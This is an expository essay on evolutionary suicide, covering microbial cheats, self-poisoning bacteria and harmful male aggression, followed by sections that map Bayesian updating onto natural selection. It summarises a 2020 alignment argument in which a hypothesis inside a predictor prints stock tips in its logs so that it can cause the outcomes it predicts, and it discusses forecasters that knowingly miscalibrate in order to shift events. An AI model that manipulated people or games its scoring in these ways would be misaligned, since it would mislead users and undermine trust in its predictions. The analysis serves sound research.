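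Selection among cells had clearly weakened the mat, which collapsed, but the population survived. Mats without cheats also eventually fail, because they grow too heavy and sink, and new sticky mutants arise after each collapse. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of multicellularity*, an account by Paul Rainey's group, describes a useful role for the cheats. A mat cannot reproduce by breaking up, because the pieces sink and die. But the non-sticky cheats can leave, and some of their descendants mutate back to the sticky form and found new mats. In a later experiment that rewarded mats for completing this cycle, the bacteria evolved a developmental switch between the two forms, so they no longer had to wait for the right mutation.

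### Cheats in a spore-forming bacterium

In the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, the harm can extend to the whole population. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, and a small minority turn into spores. This requires the cells to exchange chemical signals. Some mutants make too little signal, so they form few or no spores on their own. When mixed with normal cells, they respond to those cells' signals and form proportionally more spores than the normal cells do.

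Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed normal cells with three different cheats, one at a time. According to *MyxoEE-2*, a page by Velicer's laboratory, each cheat began as 1% of the population, which then went through five cycles of growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation on agar. A cheat that formed five times as many spores per cell as its rivals would go from 1% to 56% of the population in three cycles, and the supply of signal would shrink accordingly.

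Although the cheats belonged to the same species and were introduced at the same frequency, their effects varied widely. In some mixtures they stayed common and had little effect on total numbers. In others the population crashed, after which the cheats sometimes persisted and sometimes vanished while the normal cells recovered. In the worst cases all the cells died. A later paper, *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, reports that laboratory experiments with *Myxococcus* cheats have repeatedly produced large crashes and some extinctions.

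One cheat in these experiments mutated into a new cooperator, which the laboratory named Phoenix. Phoenix displaced the original cooperator, and the cheat it came from could not exploit it. The mutation arose by chance, and the population could easily have died out first.

Strains that form spores well on their own can also harm one another. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) starved nine natural strains in every possible pair. In most of the 36 pairings, both strains suppressed each other's spores, and some mixed populations died out. How well a strain formed spores alone poorly predicted whether it would win. Its response to being mixed mattered most, which is another form of the distinction between absolute and relative fitness. However, the strains came from distant places and would seldom meet in nature.

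The same doubt applies to the cheats, since the researchers supplied them and mixed the cells thoroughly. Wild groups may be much less vulnerable. The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* also forms spores in groups, but its natural groups consist of such close relatives that a destructive cheat mostly meets other cheats. Hamilton's rule predicts that such a cheat should not spread.

Cooperators can sometimes recover even when mixed with cheaters in the laboratory. For *Adaptation to a new environment allows cooperators to purge cheaters stochastically*, Waite and Shou engineered yeast so that cheaters had the advantage, and removed every known mechanism that might restrain them. Cooperators still took over some cultures. Both types were adapting to new conditions, and in those cultures the cooperators happened to adapt better, by enough to outweigh the disadvantage of cooperating.

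Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, built a bacterial community that needed a shared compound to survive a lethal stress. Cheats reduced the population, but in a divided habitat this helped cooperators to persist. When few cells remain, groups founded by them differ more in composition, so selection between groups has more variation to act on.

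### Yeast left close to collapse

*Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations* (Sanchez and Gore, 2013) reports a less visible harm. Yeast cells fed on table sugar secrete an enzyme that breaks it into simpler sugars. These cells, called cooperators, keep only about 1% of the simpler sugars, and the rest drifts away to other cells. A cheat strain lacks the gene for the enzyme. When cells are crowded, there is enough simple sugar for all of them, and cheats grow faster because they don't spend resources making the enzyme. When cells are sparse, the 1% that cooperators keep matters, and they grow faster than cheats.

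Every day, Sanchez and Gore let the yeast grow for 23.5 hours and then moved a small sample to fresh medium, diluting it 667-fold. They followed 60 cultures with different starting densities and proportions of cheats for five days. Cultures that started with enough cooperators spiralled toward a stable mixture in which only 8.6% of cells were cooperators. The others died out while the cooperators' share was rising. Selection favoured cooperators in those cultures, but too few were left to keep the population going.

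| | Cooperators only | Stable mixture with cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cells per microlitre after a day's growth | 59,600 | 57,800 |
| Cooperators per microlitre after normal dilution | 89 | 7 |
| Cultures surviving one 32,000-fold dilution | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Cultures surviving a sudden, lasting rise to 1,739-fold | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Cultures surviving the same rise in two steps | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

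Mixed populations were about 3% smaller than populations of cooperators alone, a difference within the measurement error. But they began each day with about a twelfth as many cooperators, which made them much less able to withstand harsh conditions. Sanchez and Gore estimated that the cheats made the populations about five times less resilient to a sudden dilution. Every mixed culture survived when the change was made in two steps, because the slower change gave the share of cooperators time to rise.

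This is strong evidence that selection can weaken a population, because the cultures differed only in whether cheats were present. It is also evidence that cheats do not inevitably destroy the populations they invade. In this system, a culture of cooperators that acquired cheats would move to the stable mixture and, if undisturbed, stay there. This outcome depends on cooperators keeping 1% of the sugar they produce. If all the sugar drifted away, they would have no advantage at any density.

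### Bacteria that poison themselves

In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a medium with 1% glucose. As the cells used the sugar, they released acids that lowered the pH from 7 to about 4, and then they died. After 24 hours, no colonies could be grown from the culture.

Adding enough buffer, which resists changes in acidity, saved the bacteria, which showed that the acid was killing them. With a moderate amount of buffer, dense cultures died and sparse ones survived. Moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt therefore rescued the population by slowing its growth, which limited the acid. Reducing the sugar also helped. When the team diluted moderately buffered cultures every day, the population rose and fell, because a dense culture one day left few survivors to produce acid the next.

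The bacteria destroyed themselves, but the experiment does not show that selection caused this. The flask held only one strain, so no type could increase in frequency relative to another. Ratzke and colleagues speculate that cells that use sugar quickly may benefit at the expense of neighbours that use it more slowly, and that the self-poisoning could therefore be the end-product of evolutionary suicide.

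Testing this would require growing the original strain in competition with a mutant that acidifies the medium more slowly. The original would have to outgrow the mutant in a shared flask, although a population of mutants alone would survive better. Some cells would also have to reach fresh medium before the crash, because neither type leaves descendants if both die in the flask.

Another possible explanation is that the bacteria evolved where their acid did little harm. *Two-tiered mutualism improves survival and competitiveness of cross-feeding soil bacteria* describes a *Bacillus* strain that acidified its medium to pH 4.1 and almost entirely died within two days. When it was grown with a *Delftia* strain, the pH stayed near 7.9 and the *Bacillus* survived. If soil usually contains such neighbours, selection would have done little to restrain acid production, and growing the strain alone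 removed that protection. However, Ratzke and colleagues report that several *Burkholderia* species sense how crowded they are and change their metabolism in time to survive, while mutants that cannot sense crowding kill themselves off.

Self-poisoning seems to occur in more than one species. Ratzke and colleagues screened 119 soil strains and tested those that changed the pH most. Of the 21 strains whose results they plot, five died at low buffer and grew at high buffer, which is about a quarter of the strains tested but only 4% of those screened. In *Oscillations in continuous culture populations of Streptococcus pneumoniae* (2008), Cornejo, Rozen and colleagues saw single clones of this disease-causing bacterium repeatedly die off and recover, with densities changing by as much as 100,000-fold. Here too, the die-offs alone cannot explain how self-destruction evolved.

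*Parallels and promising directions in the study of genetic, cultural, and moral evolution* (Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir, 2018) cites work by Michael Travisano and colleagues in which bacterial populations crashed more often as they adapted to a stressful environment. Because the experiment followed the bacteria while they evolved, it could show instability growing during adaptation, which an experiment on a single strain cannot.

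### Males that harm females

In animals, competition for mates is the most likely source of such harm. The aggressive male water striders described earlier are one example, and common lizards may be another.

In *Sex ratio bias, male aggression, and population collapse in lizards*, Le Galliard, Fitze and colleagues (2005) set up populations of the common lizard in outdoor enclosures, some with mostly male adults and some with mostly female. Where males were in excess, they directed their aggression at the females, who survived less well and had fewer young. Male deaths and departures did not increase, contrary to the usual expectation that surplus males would fight, die or leave, which would restore the balance.

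This makes the imbalance grow, because each female that dies leaves more males per remaining female. Fisher's principle does not correct this. It applies to the sex ratio of the offspring that mothers raise, and a higher death rate among adult daughters does not favour mothers who raise more daughters, because the surviving daughters have more young each but fewer survive. A population can therefore have equal numbers of each sex at birth and a large excess of adult males.

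Le Galliard and colleagues calculated that the feedback would put populations at serious risk of extinction, but they did not observe an extinction, according to BioEd Online's news report. They also set the sex ratio themselves. The study shows that male aggression can ruin a population, but it did not track the spread of a gene for aggression.

*Sex Ratio Bias Triggers Demographic Suicide in a Dense Tortoise Population* reports the same feedback in the wild. A skewed sex ratio and coercive mating have pushed a crowded tortoise population into an extinction vortex, a decline in which each loss makes further losses more likely. The study claims to be the first to document such a case outside models and experiments. As with the lizards, the evidence does not show that selection started the decline. Coercion may well have evolved because it wins matings, but the decline could have begun when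 something else made females scarce.

Pandey (2026), in *Sexual Selection Associated With an Aggressive Male Phenotype Reduces Population Size*, links the harm more directly to selection among males. Sexual selection, the part of selection that comes from differences in mating success, was associated with smaller populations when it involved aggressive males. Pandey distinguishes the harm males suffer themselves, such as from injuries and demanding displays, from the harm females suffer through harassment. Harm to females is more likely to reduce the population, because a population can usually lose some males without producing fewer young.

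Fossil evidence covers much longer periods. Ostracods are tiny crustaceans with hinged shells, and in many species the males have longer shells, which make room for large sexual organs. The shells therefore show how heavily males invested in reproduction. In 2018, Maria João Fernandes Martins and colleagues estimated that, among 93 species from the late Cretaceous of the southern United States, those with the heaviest male investment went extinct at about ten times the rate of those with the lightest.

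The difference is striking, and the data include extinct species, which surveys of living animals cannot. But a correlation across species does not show that male investment was still increasing before a species died out, or that it caused the extinction. Heavy male investment in reproduction might simply have left species less able to cope when the environment changed.

### How sexual selection can also protect

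Alyson Lumley and colleagues found the opposite in flour beetles in 2015. For six to seven years they kept some populations under strong sexual selection, for instance with many males to each female, and others under weak selection or none. They then took families from each population and repeatedly mated brothers with sisters. Inbreeding exposes harmful mutations that a second, working copy of a gene would normally hide. All the families from populations with weak or no sexual selection were extinct after ten generations, while some from populations with strong selection survived after 20.

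The explanation is that males in poor condition tend to lose the competition for mates, which helps remove their harmful mutations from the population. To see how large this benefit could be, suppose that each offspring has an average of 0.5 new harmful mutations, and that each mutation lowers its carrier's chance of surviving to breed by 1%. Mutations then accumulate until individuals carry about 0.5/0.01 = 50 of them, and a female's chance of surviving their combined effect is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

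If males now compete for mates, so that each mutation reduces a male's offspring by 10% in total, the average loss across the sexes rises to 5.5%. Individuals then carry only about nine mutations, and the females' chance of survival rises to 91%, so 50% more of them live to breed. The population still produces more offspring than it would without competition if harassment reduces each female's offspring by a fifth, but fewer if it reduces them by half, and the break-even point is about a third.

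Lumley's beetle results and Le Galliard's lizard results therefore need not contradict each other. The beetle test measured the benefit after years of selection, and it paired each female with one brother, so crowds of males could not cause harm during the test. The lizard study measured the harm in an experiment too short for selection to remove many mutations. Which effect is larger will differ between species, and the ostracod evidence suggests only that the harm, or some other disadvantage of male investment, outweighed the benefit in one group over a long period.

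### Why clear cases are hard to find

Models of evolutionary suicide far outnumbered documented cases when Daniel Rankin and Andrés López-Sepulcre reviewed the subject in *Can adaptation lead to extinction?* (2005), and they still do. This may be because evolutionary suicide is rare, but it would be hard to observe even if it were common.

Evolution toward extinction is hard to observe partly because it may be brief. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every species lasts a million years before a harmful trait spreads through it and drives it extinct, which takes 1,000 years. A biologist who examined 1,000 species would expect to find only one undergoing this process, and would have a 37% chance of finding none. Biologists could therefore see few or no cases even if every extinction happened this way.

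Extinction caused by selection leaves little evidence. Fossils seldom preserve behaviour, and the spread of a harmful variant over a few hundred generations would usually be too brief to show in the rock record. Ostracods are unusual because their shells record the relevant trait.

Other causes are also hard to rule out. In Sanchez and Gore's experiment, an outsider who found the dead cultures would have blamed the 32,000-fold dilution. That would have been partly right, since the mixed cultures were stable until then. The cheats' contribution was clear only because the six cultures without cheats survived the same dilution. A field biologist who finds that a population has died out after a drought rarely has such a comparison.

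Living species are a biased sample too, because selection between species has already removed many of those most prone to destroying themselves. Laboratory experiments are biased in the other direction, because microbiologists choose strains they already know are cheats, mix them together and exclude migrants. The share of laboratory cultures that collapse is therefore not a good estimate of how often wild populations collapse.

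Conservation work may provide better tests. Male Hawaiian monk seals, an endangered species, sometimes kill females, and according to BioEd Online, conservationists have been removing males to save some populations. If females then survived better than in comparable colonies where all the males remained, that would show that the aggression was holding numbers down. To show that selection was responsible, researchers would also have to find that aggressive males father more pups than peaceful ones, and that their sons inherit the aggression.

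## Bayes' rule as selection among hypotheses (2007–2020)

A learning system can also contain competing types, namely hypotheses that gain or lose weight according to how well they have predicted. In 2020 a writer on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend, argued that such a system could go wrong in much the same way as a population in which a harmful gene spreads. The writer drew on Yudkowsky's "Evolving to Extinction" (2007), an essay about biology on the site Read the Sequences.

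### A gene for perfect copying

Yudkowsky argues, as the Frodo gene illustrates, that a gene's frequency doesn't rise or fall according to how much the gene helps the species. The frequencies of two rival alleles add up to 1, so one can gain only what the other loses. The essay ends by calling their contest "a zero-sum game for frequency". It also gives an example of extinction caused by something other than a driving chromosome.

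Suppose a sexual species acquires a set of genes that copies DNA without errors. Most mutations are harmful, so carriers have healthier offspring than non-carriers. Useful mutations still arise in non-carriers, and the carriers' descendants can obtain them through mating, so the genes spread to fixation. Ten thousand years later an ice age begins, and the species dies out because it can no longer produce new variants.

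The copier's advantage would be small. Suppose each offspring normally gets 0.5 new harmful mutations, half from each parent, and each mutation lowers fitness by 1%. A carrier's egg or sperm has 0.25 fewer than usual. Recombination halves the accumulated difference every generation, because it separates the copier from the cleaner DNA around it. Carriers end up with about 0.5 fewer harmful mutations than non-carriers, which gives them an advantage of about 0.5%. Such a gene would need about 4,600 generations to take over a population of 100,000, by Yudkowsky's estimate of the time to fixation.

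Unlike the toxic gas gene, the copier raises mean fitness as it spreads. The harm comes later, and selection does not act against it because every generation's offspring are better off. The example ignores the extra time or energy that flawless copying would probably take, and the variation already in the species, which would let it go on adapting for a while. The argument also depends on sexual reproduction, because an asexual line that never mutated could not acquire useful mutations from others. But once the copier is fixed, the species cannot easily lose it, because no new mutation can arise to break it.

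Yudkowsky also cites an experiment in which a student who seemed to be having an epileptic seizure got help 85% of the time from a lone bystander and 31% of the time from a group of five. He speculates that hunter-gatherers may have evolved to wait for somebody else to step forward, and worries that people are now doing the same about threats to humanity's survival. The experiment is evidence that people hold back in groups, but it can't show whether selection produced the habit.

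### The frequency rule and Bayes' rule

After the copier is fixed, selection can only change the proportions of variants that the species already has. A learner that uses Bayes' rule is in that position from the start. It has a fixed set of hypotheses and gives each a weight, which is the probability that the hypothesis is right. Each hypothesis in turn gives a probability to every possible outcome. Once an outcome has occurred, the probability that hypothesis i gave it is called that hypothesis's likelihood, L_i. If p_i is the old weight, the new weight is

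p_i′ = p_i·L_i / L_mean, where L_mean = Σ p_j·L_j.

Bayes' rule is the frequency rule with likelihood in place of absolute fitness. The counterpart of mean fitness is L_mean, the overall probability that the learner gave to what happened. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of 0.2 gives heads a probability of 0.55, and all the others give it 0.5. After one toss that lands heads, its weight is 0.11/0.51, or about 0.216. This is the same calculation as for the bacteria when bad weather halved their offspring.

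Yudkowsky's essay already describes a gene's spread as information. It gives a rise from 0.00001% to 99% of the gene pool as the sign of selection. This rise multiplies the gene's odds by about a billion, or 30 doublings. For a hypothesis's odds to increase by the same factor, it would need 30 observations, each twice as likely under it as under its rivals.

Cosma Shalizi set out the identity in an appendix to *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009). He called Bayesian updating "an extra simple case of the replicator equation", because a hypothesis's likelihood does not depend on how much weight it or its rivals have. Updating corresponds to selection without mutation in a fluctuating environment. Shalizi proved that if each hypothesis's average performance settles down in the long run, and some further technical conditions hold, weight gathers on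 the hypotheses that predict best, even if all of them are wrong. He compared this to Fisher's theorem and noted that the population loses diversity in the process. He also found it hard to see how updating could succeed if past performance did not indicate future performance.

*Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (2016) applies the comparison to Frank's formula for a type's frequency after selection, although Frank denied that his approach was Bayesian. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) adds that the replicator equation is more general than Bayes' rule, because fitness can depend on the whole mix of types, whereas a likelihood cannot depend on the mix of hypotheses. The two also differ once mutation is included. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) treats each generation as a Bayesian update followed by a separate step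 in which mutation moves individuals between types. In *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (2025), organisms reproduce in proportion to the useful energy they extract from their surroundings, and as a result the population as a whole updates its implicit predictions by Bayes' rule.

In *Redefining Fitness*, Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025) use the identity to separate absolute from relative fitness. They treat each type as a hypothesis about the environment and write its fitness in a given state as α times a likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gives to that state. Because α is the same for every type, it affects only the population's size.

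In one of their examples, individuals perform one of two tasks, and leave 2 offspring if the task suits the current state of the environment and half an offspring if it does not. The likelihoods are then 4/5 and 1/5, and α is 5/2. Suppose the first state occurs in seven generations out of ten. Over those ten, the odds of performing the first task grow 4⁷/4³ = 256-fold, and the number of individuals performing it grows 16-fold. If α were half as large, selection would still favour the task that better predicts the environment, and its odds would still grow 256-fold. But the number of individuals performing it would fall to 1/64 of its starting value, and the population would eventually die out.

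Bettencourt and colleagues expect the mix of tasks to match the environment, at 70% and 30% in this case. But if each individual inherits a single fixed task, the frequency rule drives the better task to fixation. They also propose that selection in general maximises the information a population holds about its environment. Their derivation takes the environment's statistics as given, but they point out that the population becomes the environment when individuals play games with one another.

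### An advantage that no passive hypothesis can have

The probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to all possible outcomes must add up to 1, so it can assign more than its rival to some outcomes only by assigning less to others. Fitness has no such limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a non-helper leaves one more offspring than a helper whether or not its partner helps.

Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026) prove in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* that if one strategy does at least as well as another against every move an opponent can make, and better against some, then no assignment of predictions to the two strategies lets their expected payoffs serve as the evidence a Bayesian would count. This holds even if the payoffs are adjusted by amounts that all strategies share.

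The toxic gas gene has an advantage of this kind, because its carriers do 5% better than non-carriers whatever the state of the air. A hypothesis cannot be 5% ahead on every possible outcome, so it can be ahead in every round only if each outcome that occurs is one to which it gave more probability than its rivals did. A hypothesis may be able to bring this about if it can influence events, but not if it only predicts them.

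### Causing what only you predict

The 2020 argument concerns an imagined predictor that contains a large, fixed set of hypotheses. Its official output is a prediction, but it also produces diagnostic logs that every hypothesis can write to and that people read. A hypothesis could, for instance, print stock tips in the logs, and some readers might act on them.

A hypothesis gains weight by leading people to do something that it predicts and its rivals do not. Using the logs to make the world more predictable gives it no advantage if every hypothesis's predictions improve equally.

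For a worked example, let the learner predict each day whether a share price will jump. On a normal day it does not, and every hypothesis gives that outcome a probability of 0.9. Now suppose that one hypothesis, the manipulator, prints a tip every day that makes readers buy, so the price jumps. The manipulator gives a jump a probability of 0.8 and the others give it 0.1. Its odds therefore rise eightfold each day. The learner's loss is −ln of the probability it gave to what happened, so a good prediction has a loss near zero. If the manipulator starts with a weight of 0.1%, the results are:

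| Days of tips so far | Manipulator's weight | Probability the learner gives to the next jump | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.101 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.106 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 6.0% | 0.142 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 33.9% | 0.337 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 80.4% | 0.663 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 97.0% | 0.779 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 99.6% | 0.797 | 0.23 |

The loss settles at −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Before the tips began it was −ln 0.9, or 0.105, so the learner ends up predicting worse than it would have without interference.

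A helpful hypothesis might instead send messages that calm the market so visibly that every hypothesis assigns a quiet day a probability of 0.99. The learner's loss would drop to 0.01, but the helpful hypothesis's weight would not change, because all the likelihoods are equal. If it alone assigned 0.99 and the others stayed at 0.9, its odds would grow by 10% a day, still far less than the manipulator's eightfold increase.

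This gap arises because a hypothesis cannot assign any outcome a probability above 1. If its rivals assigned an outcome probability 0.9, its odds against them can grow at most 1.11-fold when that outcome occurs. If they assigned it 0.1, the limit is tenfold, and if they assigned it 0.001, a thousandfold. A hypothesis that can influence events therefore has the most to gain from causing those to which the rest of the learner assigns the lowest probability. The 2020 argument includes an analogy to a betting market on how long public figures will live, where a trader can profit by buying bets on an unlikely death and then causing it.

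Price's two terms apply here as well. When the tips begin, the average likelihood falls from 0.9 to 0.101. This fall is an environment term, because it comes from a change in events. Updating then raises the average likelihood every day, as the variance formula requires, but only to 0.8.

In the original set-up, people give more attention to messages from more probable hypotheses, which makes the manipulator more like the gas gene. Suppose that the chance of readers acting on the tip equals the manipulator's weight, and that the manipulator correctly predicts which days they will act. On other days it makes the same prediction as the other hypotheses. Its first success then takes about 1,000 days on average and its second another 126, but after four successes it succeeds on most days. The average loss per day rises from 0.11 at the start to 0.44 when the manipulator has a third of the weight,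 then falls to 0.22. The manipulator's own success increases the harm, and the update does not penalise it for this.

### How much damage would it do?

The usual guarantee for Bayes' rule still holds. Over any run of days, the product of the learner's probabilities is at least the manipulator's starting weight times the product of the manipulator's probabilities. The learner's total loss can therefore exceed the manipulator's by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however long the run. But the guarantee compares the learner with its hypotheses only on the events that occurred, and doesn't cover the easier events that would have occurred without the tips.

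The final loss is 0.22 because the manipulator gives the jumps a probability of only 0.8. If another hypothesis gave them 0.95, its weight relative to the manipulator's would grow by a factor of 0.95/0.8 each day, and the learner's loss would settle at 0.05, lower than before the tips began. A single manipulator may therefore leave the world quite easy to predict, even though its readers have lost money on bad tips.

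The stronger claim is that the learner comes to be dominated by hypotheses that make events as unpredictable as possible for the learner, provided that some hypothesis can still predict them. This requires repeated surprises. A second manipulator might make the price fall, an outcome to which the first assigns a probability of 0.1, and the cycle of high loss would start again. Whether this could continue depends on how much influence a hypothesis with little weight has. If readers mostly follow the messages of the leading hypothesis, other hypotheses will seldom be able to bring about outcomes that it predicts poorly.

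The argument's author calls the comparison with extinction hyperbole, since nothing in the model corresponds to an extinction event. Every likelihood is at most 1, so without the division by L_mean the total weight could only shrink, like a population whose mean fitness is below 1. The division restores the total to 1 after each observation. Population size also cancels out of the frequency rule for natural selection, but the number of real animals can still reach zero, whereas a learner can predict badly for ever unless somebody switches it off. The author also finds it unclear in what sense Bayesian updates optimise anything, although accuracy is an obvious candidate.

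### Objections and replies

One commenter objected that a hypothesis in probability theory is just an event, which is static and so cannot print messages or want a better score. The author replied that in an actual program a hypothesis might be a piece of code that does many things, and that "want" was shorthand. Hypotheses that behave as if they want a better score tend to gain weight, so the influential ones are likely to behave this way. The reply is fair, but it limits the argument to learners whose hypotheses are programs that can affect the world, so a set of fixed formulas for tomorrow's temperature would be safe.

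No hypothesis has to plan its manipulation, either. Writing random messages can bring an advantage if the learner has to predict the contents of the logs themselves, as a reply to another commenter's doubts explained. A hypothesis that prints a random digit each day, and has that digit available when it makes its prediction, can give it a probability near 1, while its rivals can only give it 0.1. If the messages matter only through readers' reactions, however, there is no reason to expect a hypothesis that writes at random to predict those reactions better than its rivals.

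The discussion did not raise the difficulty that Bayes' rule scores a hypothesis by its predictions and not by the messages it prints. Suppose the learner also contains a copycat, which makes the same predictions as the manipulator but prints nothing. Both gain eightfold a day, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. Selection favours predicting the jumps, and causing them brings no further advantage. (A gene that protected its carriers from the toxic gas without releasing any would likewise do as well as the gas gene.) If copycats took most of the weight and readers therefore stopped noticing the manipulator, the jumps would end and the copycats would start to lose weight. A manipulator can avoid being matched by a copycat only if its plans are hard to predict from outside, for instance because it chooses them at random and does not reveal the result.

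A third commenter suggested that a bad implementation was at fault, arguing that the logs exist to help people understand the hypotheses, and that people who really understood them would probably not be manipulated. The author asked whether a good implementation would have to do without diagnostic logs, and pointed out that even a brain has side channels, such as the electrical activity that an EEG records. Better logs might well defeat a crude stock tip. More importantly, the author replied, the problem can arise without a separate channel if people use the predictions to make decisions.

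Suppose a company uses the learner's forecasts to choose between two suppliers each week. All the hypotheses predict the familiar supplier's deliveries equally well, assigning probability 0.9 to what happens. For the unfamiliar supplier, one hypothesis assigns 0.8 to what happens and the others assign 0.1. If that hypothesis also forecasts large savings from the unfamiliar supplier, the company is more likely to choose it, and each week that it does, the hypothesis's odds rise eightfold. The author concedes that cases like this are less clear-cut than the one with the logs. The savings are also a prediction, so the hypothesis will lose weight if they fail to appear.

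This is also less clearly a failure, because the hypothesis contains information about the unfamiliar supplier that its rivals lack. A commenter made a similar point about learners that choose their own training examples. Parts of such a learner might compete to have it pick examples on which they do well, but they can do well only by capturing something true about the data. The commenter considered this a fault only when the learner has manufactured the facts, as if someone won a trivia contest by having the questions set on a story they wrote. The stock tips fit that description, since the manipulator's only extra information is about a price jump that it causes.

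## Predictions that change what they predict (2019 onward)

In the stock-tip example, one hypothesis gained weight by causing the price jumps it predicted. A forecast can also change events because people read it. If a newspaper predicts a bank run, customers may rush to withdraw their money. A forecaster can keep correcting its forecasts toward whatever happens, or it can choose a forecast partly for what it will cause. These methods lead to different forecasts, and natural selection resembles the first method.

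### Stop-gradients

Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019), an online essay on AI alignment that its author describes as rough intuitions, starts from the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching while the others keep theirs. If all players are in the same position, the equilibrium strategy a* is the value of a that maximises

u(a, a*),

where u is a player's payoff. The player's strategy affects the payoff in two ways. The first argument, a, covers the direct effects of the player's actions. The second, a*, is there because the other players know the strategy and respond to it. The player maximises over the first argument and treats the second as given.

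In the hawk-dove game, for example, every strategy averages 0.5 points against opponents at the equilibrium. But if opponents could learn an animal's strategy in advance, they would always retreat from an animal that always fought, and that animal would score 2 points. Demski makes the same point about chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

Demski calls this pattern "directionality", and his colleague Scott Garrabrant calls it a stop-gradient. Many learning programs improve by following a gradient, which shows how a small change in each setting would change their score. Software functions such as TensorFlow's *tf.stop_gradient* pass a value on unchanged but treat it as a constant when calculating the gradient. At a Nash equilibrium, the player similarly improves its strategy through one channel of influence while holding the other constant.

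Selection has the same form, because in every generation it takes the current mix of types as given.

### A forecast that raises its own chances

Suppose a website forecasts whether concerts will sell out, and a confident forecast makes fans hurry to buy tickets. If the site publishes a probability of q, the concert sells out with probability

f(q) = 0.3 + 0.6q.

The site can start with any forecast and repeatedly replace it with the observed frequency. Suppose 60% of concerts sell out when it forecasts 50%. A forecast of 60% then leads to 66% selling out, and a forecast of 66% leads to 69.6%. Each correction removes 40% of the remaining distance to 75%. A forecast of 75% makes 75% of concerts sell out, so it is a fixed point, like the stable mix of hawks and doves.

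Now suppose that the forecaster wants the highest expected log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that it gave to what happened. This score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster who cannot influence the event does best by reporting exactly what it believes. The concert forecaster can influence the event:

| Forecast | Concerts that sell out | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
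| 50% | 60% | −0.693 |
| 75% | 75% | −0.562 |
| 90% | 84% | −0.457 |
| 95.3% | 87.2% | −0.434 |
| 99% | 89.4% | −0.497 |

The best-scoring forecast is about 95%, although only 87% of concerts then sell out. Raising the forecast from 75% to 95.3% makes the outcome easier to predict, which by itself would improve the score by 0.179. Overstating the probability worsens the score by 0.051, so the net improvement is 0.128. A forecaster who says 75% is calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the forecasts imply, but one who knowingly gives a miscalibrated forecast of 95% scores better.

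The slope of the expected score shows where the two forecasters part:

(f(q) − q) / (q(1 − q)) + 0.6·ln(q/(1 − q)).

The first term is the gain from moving the forecast closer to the event's current probability, and the second is the gain from changing that probability. At 75% the first term is zero but the second is +0.66. A learner that applies a stop-gradient to f(q) follows only the first term, so it stays at 75%.

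*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) shows how ordinary training can have this effect. If a program adjusts its forecast after each concert to improve the score for the outcome it has just seen, the average adjustment follows the first term alone, because the calculation treats the outcome as fixed even though it depended on the forecast. A program that tries out different forecasts and repeats those that earn high scores follows both terms and ends up near 95%. Both programs use the same scoring rule, so the rule alone does not determine which forecast a program will learn to make.

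### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of models whose predictions affect their own data. One example is a bank that charges high interest to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Companies usually deal with shifting data by retraining their models on the latest results, and Perdomo and colleagues study where repeated retraining leads.

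Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise when people act on its predictions. They distinguish two kinds of model:

- A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself, so comparing two models means comparing each on its own data.
- A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data D(θ*) that it has produced, where θ* is its own settings. Retraining it would change nothing.

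In the concert example, a forecast of 75% is stable and a forecast of 95.3% is optimal under the log score. Treutlein and Hudson model this as a game in which one player chooses the forecast and the other sets the event's probability to the value that forecast would produce. If each player takes the other's choice as given, the Nash equilibria are the stable forecasts. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the response, it chooses the optimal forecast.

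Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

ε measures how far the data shift when the settings change, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β is the fastest rate at which the loss's slope changes with the settings or the data. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the concert forecasts with squared error as the loss, ε is 0.6 and both γ and β are 2, so the theorem gives a factor of 0.6, which matches the corrections above.

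Retraining can fail if any of these conditions is missing. Suppose a traffic forecast of 50% or more makes every driver avoid a road, while a lower forecast fills it. No forecast is stable, so the retrained forecast alternates between 0 and 100% forever.

Even when a stable forecast exists, full retraining may overshoot it. Suppose that the stable forecast is 50% and that, near it, raising the forecast by one point lowers the event's probability by two. Full retraining moves the forecast from 51% to 48%, then to 54% and 42%. Correcting only a quarter of the gap each time moves it from 51% to 50.25% and then closer and closer to 50%. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small enough steps work near any fixed point where raising the forecast by one point raises f by less than one point or lowers it by any amount. Step size mattered in the same way for the rock-paper-scissors populations.

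According to *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), retraining on the results of the last two rounds, instead of only the latest, guarantees convergence even when predictions influence outcomes somewhat more strongly. The limit on that influence rises by about 15% by the paper's measure. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still presents the 2020 theorem as the basic convergence result and states that convergence is not guaranteed without the theorem's assumptions.

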